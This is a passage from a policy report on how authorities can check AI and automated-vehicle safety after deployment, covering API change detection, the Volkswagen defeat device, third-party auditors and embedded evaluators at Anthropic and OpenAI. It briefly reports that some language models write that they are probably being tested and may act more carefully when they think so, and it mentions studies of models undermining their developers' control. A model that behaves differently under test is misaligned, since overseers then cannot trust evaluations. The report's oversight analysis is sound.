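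In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of alterations, such as rounding a model's internal numbers or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven of the services gave measurably different answers. About one or two would have done so by chance, so most of the differences were probably real. Some services' answers differed more from the reference than a completely different model's would have.

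Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had less success with text alone. The same kind of test detected rounded versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. Programs trained to tell a rounded model's text from the original's did no better than guessing.

An authority that wants to test continuously also has to consider cost and false alarms. An hourly test at the 5 per cent level would give about 438 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made frequent testing much cheaper by using token probabilities as well as text. A model gives every possible token a probability before choosing one, and some services disclose the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The team sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and repeated this ten times.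 They then averaged the logarithms for each token and compared the averages with earlier ones. This could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, disclosed these logarithms.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the tokens it outputs. With a setting called temperature at zero, a model should always choose its most likely token. For some prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation decide between them. Even a very small change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then comes up every time. The team looked for such prompts by trying random ones three times each, and found at least one for 78 per cent of the 131 services they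 tested.

A check consists of sending five of these prompts three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies to a prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough. The chance that this happens with all five is one in 1,024. To reduce false alarms further, the team counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

| Method | Replies per check | Accuracy in controlled tests | Cost | Changes found in commercial services |
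|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole answers | About 250 | Median of 77.4% of alterations detected, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 services differed from the published model |
| Tracking log-probabilities | 10 | 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 189 services over four months; 9 changes on 14 services at Fireworks, 11 on 71 at Chutes |
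| Near-tied prompts | 15 | 0.90 on the same scale | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | 8 of 53 services changed in 23 days |

The yearly costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, and the two accuracy scores come from slightly different sets of models. The eight changes in the last row amount to about 2.4 per service per year. The researchers chose inexpensive services, so the rate may differ for the large developers' own services. A public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven may have come from similar replacements, new hardware or something else.

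Authorities can best use these cheap methods to decide when to repeat a full safety evaluation. The methods can't show whether a change is harmful, and they can miss faults that affect only some users. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, 16 per cent of requests to one model were affected, so a small test could easily have reached only healthy servers. They also cite three incidents in which people using xAI's Grok on the social network X got a version with altered instructions. Someone testing Grok through the service for developers might have got a version without them.

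AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, so a change in their actions may matter more than a change in their wording. *AgentProv* (2026) presents an agent with standard situations, records which tool it chooses, and compares how often it chooses each tool with earlier results. If an agent used to ask permission before deleting files in 95 of 100 trials and now asks in 70, an authority would want to know, even if the agent's wording has barely changed.

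### Retesting vehicles from the field

For cars, the equivalent is for the authority to borrow or buy vehicles from their owners and repeat the approval tests. The manufacturer should not supply the cars, because it could choose those most likely to pass. The authority should read the software's fingerprint before each test and include cars of different ages, some with scratched lenses or replaced windscreens.

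A few test runs can easily miss a change in behaviour. If an updated system now fails to stop for a child-sized dummy one time in ten, it has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten runs in a row. The authority needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. It should also keep the full results from the original approval, because a record of "passed" doesn't give enough detail for a comparison.

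Retesting can help separate the causes. If a three-year-old car fails and a new one with the same software passes, worn sensors are a likely cause. If both fail and a car with the originally approved software passes, the update probably caused the failure. But a test with the same dummy, lane markings and weather as at approval cannot show how the system handles a street that has changed since. The authority has to check that by driving on public roads, especially where owners have started to use the system more.

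The approval tests have another weakness, which is that the manufacturer knows what they are. Volkswagen took advantage of this for years.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. Diesel cars in Europe were known to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. American limits were stricter, and the group hoped to show that manufacturers could meet them in normal driving.

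The engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They connected portable measuring equipment to each car's exhaust pipe and drove through Californian cities, over hills and along motorways. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. In May 2014 they reported that the Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW had mostly stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board.

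This did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Hills, heavy loads or a faulty part can all increase emissions, and the engineers had tested only one car of each model. Volkswagen gave the regulators technical explanations of this kind for more than a year. In December 2014 it began to recall almost 500,000 American cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem.

The California regulator tested an updated car in May 2015 and found that it still emitted far too much on the road. Its engineers then changed the laboratory test to run one part of the standard driving cycle repeatedly, and the emissions rose as the run went on. The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for 2016 until the company could explain the results. On 3 September 2015, about 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted that its software had been designed to recognise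 the official test.

The software detected the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers, so its wheels turn for a long time while the steering wheel hardly moves. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had this type of software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

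None of the version checks would have exposed this. The cars on the road had the same software as the cars that passed the test, so the fingerprints would have matched and remote attestation would have confirmed the match. Repeating the official test on more cars would only have produced more passes. The engineers discovered the problem by measuring the same thing under different conditions and did not need to see the code.

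### What EU law added

The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2011, and the scandal gave governments a strong reason to adopt it. New car types have had to pass it since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. Portable equipment measures the car's emissions as it is driven on public roads, on a route that must fall within broad limits but is not fixed in advance. At first the EU allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, a generous concession to manufacturers.

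The EU also added tests of cars already in use. Since 2019, an approval authority has had to check at least 5 per cent of each manufacturer's emission families (groups of models with similar engines and controls) every year, or two families if that is more. Accredited independent laboratories may run these tests too.

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, extends testing beyond emissions. Every member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, and at least five in total. The Commission can also test vehicles and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. Authorities can also demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms.

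These reforms are a good model for automated driving, but the minimum numbers are low. A country with three million new vehicles a year has to test only 75, spread over every make and every rule from brakes to noise. If tests were shared out in proportion to sales, a type that sold 20,000 vehicles a year would be tested once every two years on average. An authority would have to single out automated vehicles and repeat each test far more often than it would for a headlamp.

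### Systems that can recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised a test, but an AI system might learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. If a driving model's training data include many recordings from test tracks, the model could learn to brake hard for a dummy on an empty road without learning to brake as well for a real child between parked cars. It would then pass the test but perform worse on the road than the result suggested.

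Language models can go further, because they can reason about their situation. Test questions often look artificial, and some models have written in their working notes that they were probably being tested. If a model then behaves more carefully, the result could be a poor guide to how it acts when it doesn't expect a test. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could also distort the results, by recognising an auditor's questions and sending them to the advertised model while a cheaper one answers everybody else.

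The remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary use as closely as possible. An authority can take its questions from real requests, with the personal details removed, and send them from ordinary accounts at ordinary times. It can borrow cars from owners without telling the manufacturer which ones. It can also compare results between conditions, as the engineers in West Virginia did, by giving a system the same task once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary use. If the system is much more careful in the obvious test, that difference is a finding even if the system passes both times.

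There are limits to how far tests can be disguised as normal use. Testers cannot put a child in front of a car on a public road, and a realistic test request for help with a dangerous crime may be hard for both the model and the company's security staff to tell from a real one. For the most dangerous behaviour, an authority will have to combine staged tests with raw records from normal use, which cannot be skewed by the system recognising a test.

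Secrecy also conflicts with Abraham and Bucknall's suggestion that legally protected testers might have to notify the provider. A provider notified before a test could prepare for it, so it would be better to let testers give notice afterwards.

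## Who does the checking, and how much their word is worth

Someone has to draw the sample of recordings, borrow the cars and send the disguised test questions. How much an authority can rely on the results depends on who chose the checkers, who pays them and what they were allowed to see.

| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | Can it publish? | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
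| Authority's own staff | The state | Taxpayers, or manufacturers through fees | Whatever the law lets them demand | Often, except for trade secrets and personal data | Courts, parliament, public auditors |
| Technical service or notified body | A public authority designates it; the manufacturer usually chooses among those designated | Manufacturer | Documents, premises, test vehicles or devices | Rarely; its findings go to the manufacturer and the authority | The designating authority |
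| Accredited verifier | An accreditation body admits it; the manufacturer usually chooses | Manufacturer | Records it needs for its opinion | Usually only the opinion | The accreditation body |
| Independent data registry | A government or professional body | Public funds or a levy on manufacturers | Results sent in by hospitals, police or insurers | Yes, usually as totals | Its board and outside researchers |
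| Assessor inside the company | The company | The company, or the assessor's own donors | What the company agrees to show | Yes, after the company has removed confidential material | Usually nobody |

The authority's own staff are the obvious choice, because the manufacturer can't dismiss them and they can use the authority's legal powers. But it is hard to find enough of them, because an engineer who can work out why a driving model failed to brake can usually earn more at a manufacturer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification, and that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

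An authority may also be lenient with a system it approved, since a serious fault would embarrass the people who signed the certificate. Britain's planned investigation function could help if its investigators are separate from the people who authorise vehicles.

Technical services test vehicles for approval authorities, and notified bodies do similar work on medical devices. Most are private organisations. A public authority has to designate them, but the manufacturer normally picks one and pays its fees, so a strict one may lose customers.

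The best-known failure of this arrangement involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never inspected the implants or the company's business records during that period. In 2010 French authorities found that the company had been using industrial silicone. Invoices for the silicone might have revealed this years earlier, but the court ruled in 2017 that the law in force during the visits did not generally require notified bodies to examine business records or arrive unannounced. The EU's newer device rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

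A registry collects results from the people who treat patients instead of checking what the manufacturer wrote. Australian hospitals report nearly every hip replacement to a national registry, including second operations to replace an artificial hip that failed. The registry's data showed that one model, DePuy's ASR, needed replacing unusually often. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in 2010. The Australian government pays for the registry through a levy on companies that sell implants, so a company can't cut off the money because it dislikes a result.

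A similar registry for software that reads scans could link each scan to any later cancer diagnosis. It would work less well for cars, because insurers and hospitals rarely know whether the software was driving.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A verifier has to tell readers how thoroughly it checked a report. Accountants' standard terms for this are "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance", which are set out in ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking information other than past financial accounts. In both cases, the verifier gives a conclusion on whether the report is materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to affect the decisions of the people who use it.

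For reasonable assurance, the verifier gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. It then gives a positive opinion, for example that the report correctly states the year's crashes in all material respects. Auditors of company accounts aim for this level of assurance, which is high but not a guarantee.

For limited assurance, the verifier does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. It concludes only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a material misstatement. That statement could be true even if the verifier had checked very little, so the standard requires it to do enough work for the assurance to be meaningful and to summarise that work. The summary is often more informative than the conclusion.

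ISAE 3000 does not specify how to check a report on automated cars. The table shows one sensible way to apply the two levels to the invented fleet, which reported 60 crashes.

| Procedure | What it can reveal | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace reported crashes back to raw records | Crashes described wrongly | Check a few and ask staff how they handled the rest | Reclassify all 60 from the recordings |
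| Trace raw records forward to the report | Crashes left out | Ask how reviewers decide and watch a few recordings marked non-reportable | Review a random sample large enough to find a material number of omissions, then search police and insurance records |
| Re-run the calculations | Wrong totals, distances or rates | Recalculate the headline rate and compare it with last year's | Rebuild the rate from the vehicles' logs and compare distances with odometer readings |

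A verifier that worked only backwards from the report would not find the 15 missing crashes, so both levels of assurance include some forward tracing. Only reasonable assurance also includes a search of outside records, which can find crashes that no car recorded.

The authority has to decide how large an error counts as material. If the limit were 5 per cent, a manufacturer with 60 crashes could be wrong by three and still receive a clean opinion, but not if the verifier found 15 missing. A percentage is a poor rule for rare and serious events, though, because one unreported death is material however accurately the manufacturer counted minor crashes.

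One objection to reasonable assurance is its cost. If the work takes five people four weeks, at $1,500 per person per day, it costs $150,000, or $7.50 for each of the 20,000 vehicles. For a fleet of 1,500, the same work would cost $100 per vehicle, which a small manufacturer might fairly object to. But a fleet of that size has only a few crashes a year, so the authority's own staff could examine them all.

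### The EU's emissions trading system

The European Union's emissions trading system, which covers power stations, factories, airlines and, more recently, ships, has relied on outside verifiers since 2005. An operator must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Allowances cost money, so an operator saves by understating its emissions, much as a manufacturer may gain by leaving a crash out of its reports.

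The operator of a factory or power station writes a monitoring plan, setting out what it will measure, which meters it will use and how it will fill gaps in the data. The national authority must approve the plan and any significant change to it. After each year ends, the operator writes an emissions report and hires an accredited verifier to check it. The verifier normally visits the site and must reach reasonable assurance that the report contains no material errors. Errors usually count as material above 5 per cent of reported emissions, or above 2 per cent for installations that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The operator sends the verified report to the authority, which can examine it further and make its own conservative estimate if the report is inadequate. A national accreditation body assesses the verifier's competence and can suspend it.

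The monitoring plan would be the most useful part to copy. A car manufacturer would have to state in advance how hard an impact must be for the car to record it, how reviewers classify the recordings and how the company measures distance. The authority would then have seen the threshold that made the manufacturer in the invented example miss 15 crashes, and could have asked for a test with a dummy cyclist before approving it.

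Emissions are easier to verify than crashes. A plant that burns 2,000 terajoules of natural gas emits about 112,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 56.1 tonnes per terajoule. The verifier can compare the plant's gas meter with the supplier's invoices, and the supplier has a strong incentive to charge for all the gas it delivered. Crashes have no equivalent invoices, and insurance claims are an incomplete substitute.

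The operator chooses and pays the verifier, a weakness the system shares with notified bodies. A lead auditor has to take a break from a client after several years, but the firm can keep the client. In 2015 the European Court of Auditors criticised national authorities for applying the monitoring and verification rules unevenly. It is hard to tell from the verified reports how much this matters, because a verifier will give a clean opinion both when it misses errors and when there are none to report. Someone has to repeat the measurements to find out which happened.

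### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat's plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. In the experiment, the researchers repeated the auditors' measurements.

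The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator trusted the audits so little that it hardly reviewed them.

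The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
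- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, where the colleges found 19 per cent. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor trying to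 flatter its client would hardly overstate the client's pollution, so these auditors probably hadn't measured properly and had written down a safe number.

Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

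About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator had a record of acting on reports of high pollution and reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. In the earlier calculation about hiding an event, honest audits raised the chance of discovery, q, for plants that already had reason to fear the penalty, F.

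The experiment is unusually good evidence, because plants were assigned to the new system at random and the researchers measured pollution themselves. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the random assignment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. About 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a given year, roughly the same in both groups, so better incentives for auditors did not bring in the missing reports.

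### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat could arise in any industry, because an auditor that depends on its client for next year's work has a reason to be lenient whether it measures soot or reviews crash recordings. On paper, Gujarat's safeguards also looked much like those for accredited verifiers in Europe. Europe's accreditation bodies may enforce theirs better, but certification and rotation alone are weak grounds for trust.

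Backchecks are harder to use for AI systems. A factory that pollutes on Monday will probably pollute the following week, so a second team can take its own reading. A crash happens only once, and a second verifier has to work from the same recording as the first. If the manufacturer has altered the recording, both verifiers will reach the same wrong answer, which makes the fingerprints held by an outside party more important. A second verifier can still catch a first one that was careless or too friendly to the manufacturer, and it can repeat tests of the system itself.

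The readings in Gujarat were also numbers that two competent teams should roughly agree on, whereas honest reviewers may disagree about whether a car drove as well as a competent and careful human. If an authority paid reviewers for matching a second opinion on that kind of question, they might learn to guess the second reviewer's answer. It would be better to tie pay to matters of fact, such as whether the car touched the cyclist and whether the software was driving.

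The supply of verifiers is another problem. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two groups of plants. Far fewer organisations can judge a driving model or a large language model, and some of those have already worked for the companies they would assess. If there were only three candidates and two had a conflict of interest, choosing among them at random would do little to make the check independent.

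An authority could start with central payment, which does not need a large pool. It could charge each manufacturer according to the distance its vehicles drive, pay the verifier itself, and have a second verifier repeat a fifth of the work without warning. The manufacturer would still bear the cost, but the verifier's customer would be the authority.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, began letting outside assessors work inside the company in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this. Evaluators used to test a model shortly before its public release, but a model can cause serious harm earlier, while only the company's staff are using it. Outsiders also can't tell from the finished model whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo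 evaluates AI models and was seeking this kind of work for itself, but the argument is sound and resembles the case for auditing a car manufacturer's process as well as its data.

In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. They received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it significant free use of their models.

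METR had already started the work in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and some fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

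METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement on redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

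Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the older terms allowed it to veto publication altogether. The difference from the later review probably has less to do with the terms than with what METR saw. The earlier reviewers had only the company's internal risk report, while the later team had seen far more sensitive data. Deeper access may give a verifier a better basis for its opinion but leave its readers with less of the evidence.

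Readers of company accounts similarly never see the auditor's working papers. They still have some reason to trust the auditor's opinion, because in many countries a public oversight body inspects a sample of those papers and can penalise the auditor. METR has no such overseer, but an authority bound by confidentiality could check its work by reading the unredacted report and some of the evidence behind it.

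METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, though only mildly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but added that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. A finding that threatened a major product would be a harder test of the arrangement.

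Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but most of its objections still apply. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This last objection is the most serious, because an assessor that the company can dismiss has to consider, before reporting each unwelcome finding, whether it will be invited back. Social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but METR could disclose them or keep the people concerned off the project.

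### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

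Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Part of the work is close to tracing raw records forward to a report. Apollo will have access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and will assess whether models tried to undermine that control while staff were using them. METR will do similar work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It will search samples of the records for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

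OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

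This rule has a fair purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may be passing on a rumour. Its effect would depend on which records the assessor could see. Suppose an assessor under the same terms had been at Cruise on 3 October 2023, when more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian. If an engineer had mentioned this, the assessor could not have published it on the engineer's word. The assessor could have confirmed it within a minute by watching the 45-second video, but without access to the video would have had to wait for Cruise to confirm a fact that Cruise had left out of its report.

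*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, details the terms of a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts computing and workspace but no other compensation. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers can judge Transluce's opinion better if they know what access it was denied.

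The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. California's law on frontier models requires developers to report certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, and internal models are a likely place for such cases. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the organisation being assessed, so a public authority would still depend on OpenAI to pass on what Transluce found.

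Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an authority should treat it as help for the manufacturer rather than as a check on it.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Companies reasonably worry that an assessor with access to several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules reduce the risk of a leak but depend on people following them.

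Assessors also have secrets to protect, because a company that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and explores using cryptography and specialised hardware to provide it. In one arrangement, the company encrypts its model's weights, the assessor encrypts the questions, and both send them to a protected processor. The processor first proves by remote attestation which program it is running. It then decrypts the weights and questions internally, runs the test and releases only the score, so neither side sees the other's material.

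Cryptography would suit a fixed set of test questions, but it would not help an assessor who needs to read incident files or ask an engineer why an alarm was switched off. For that work, secrecy agreements and a confidential copy for the authority are more practical.

### Proposals for a standard method

Each of the embedded assessors negotiated its own terms and chose its own methods, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure. The assessor first maps who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, then interviews those people using a set list of questions. It scores both the process and the results against a table of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations in a format adapted from accounting.

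Kim and colleagues use the word "assurance" differently from accountants. For them, an audit looks at a system's results, usually after deployment, while assurance also covers the process and aims to help the organisation improve. Under ISAE 3000, assurance means a verifier's conclusion for the people who rely on a report. An authority that asked for "assurance" without defining it could receive advice on improvement when it wanted an opinion on whether the crash count was right.

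The team tried the procedure on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. It also interviewed six experts. The procedure revealed problems specific to each system, and the results suggested that it was usable in two very different organisations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is early, and it comes mostly from the people who designed the procedure. They had no independent measurement, such as the backchecks in Gujarat, to compare with their findings, so they could not tell how many problems they had missed.

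Before relying on verifiers, an authority could test how many errors they miss. It could plant known errors in some of a set of in-service reports and give the whole set, with the raw records, to several verifiers, some paid by the manufacturer and some from a central fund. The share of planted errors that each group found would show whether who pays the verifiers matters as much for crash recordings as it seems to have for soot.

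## What the authority does with a report

A verifier's opinion helps an authority judge how far to trust a report, but the authority must still decide what to do about the crashes in it. Suppose the authority has just received the invented manufacturer's annual report, with its 60 crashes over 300 million kilometres.

### Sorting the reports

An official first checks that the report is complete. Each crash needs a date, a place, a software version and the date the manufacturer learned of it. The official can also compare the annual report with the urgent notices the manufacturer sent during the year, which requires no site visit. If the manufacturer sent notices of 22 crashes and the annual report lists only 21 of them, the report has left one out.

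The authority then decides which crashes to investigate. If a full investigation takes one engineer 15 working days, investigating 60 crashes from a single manufacturer would keep about four engineers busy for a year. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence on Britain's planned scheme, proposes considering both the harm done and the risk to future safety when choosing which crashes to investigate.

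The harm a crash causes can be a poor guide to future risk. A drunk driver who hits a stationary automated car may kill someone, but the crash reveals little about the car's software. If an automated car hits a cyclist and fails to register the contact, the cyclist may only bruise a wrist, but 20,000 other cars may have the same fault. An authority that ranked crashes by injury alone would put this one near the bottom.

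Triage also relies on the manufacturer's descriptions, so the authority will probably overlook a crash that the manufacturer wrongly describes as a scrape with the kerb. The authority should therefore also investigate a few low-ranked crashes chosen at random.

The authority compares the manufacturer's account of the crashes it selects with other evidence. The British scheme would let the regulator require the police and highway authorities to share what they know, and the regulator could also use camera footage and complaints. If the other evidence differs from the manufacturer's account, the authority questions the manufacturer and asks for the raw record. If the answers are poor, it inspects the manufacturer's premises.

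The authority then has to choose a remedy, and the strictest one may not be the safest. The invented fleet's crashes rose from 20 to 40 per half-year after its June update. If people driving themselves would have had 0.5 crashes per million kilometres on the same roads, suspending the system for six months would lead to about 75 crashes over the same distance, compared with about 40 if the update stayed in place. If the update caused the increase, ordering the manufacturer to restore the earlier version would reduce crashes to about 20, provided that version has no security holes that the update closed.

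A narrower restriction may be enough if the crashes have something in common. For example, an authority could bar the system from city streets at night but leave it available on motorways. Whatever the authority orders, it should test the result itself, since Volkswagen's 2014 recall was supposed to fix the emissions problem and did not.

### What the Transport Research Laboratory proposed

Perren and colleagues worked out much of this process at the Transport Research Laboratory, a British research company. Under their scheme, the police, the regulator and independent investigators would respond jointly to any collision that caused injury. The regulator would search the periodic reports for trends. It would also deal with faults in the driving system, while the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already polices vehicle safety in Britain, would deal with other faults, such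 as those in the brakes.

The plan divides the routine analysis of safety data into ten tasks. Perren and colleagues made the manufacturer accountable for the first five, from collecting the data to calculating the safety indicators, while the regulator is only informed. The regulator takes over for the comparisons with human driving and with the system's own past performance. It also drafts any new requirements, for which the approval authority is accountable.

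The manufacturer would also be the first to investigate each event and identify its causes, so the regulator would start from an indicator and an explanation that the manufacturer had already produced. Comparing the invented fleet's reported rate with the human rate would not reveal the 15 missing crashes. To find them, the regulator would depend on the plan's other safeguards, such as audits and police reports. It could reduce this dependence by recalculating one indicator a year from the vehicles' logs.

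### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the government unusually extensive powers to check a manufacturer's account. Every authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal. The government can require that company to collect and share data for a stated purpose, and to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides.

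If the government needs more information, it can issue an information notice with a deadline. The notice can require the company to produce data in a form that does not yet exist, rather than hand over millions of lines in its own log format. The government can also summon people for interview and, with a magistrate's warrant, search premises and seize equipment. Seizing equipment may be less effective than it used to be, because the records may be encrypted or on another company's servers. The UK government has asked for evidence on this problem.

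Under section 24 of the Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety. Withholding required information can also be an offence. Cruise's written report, which covered events only up to the car's first stop, would be an obvious candidate for prosecution under such rules.

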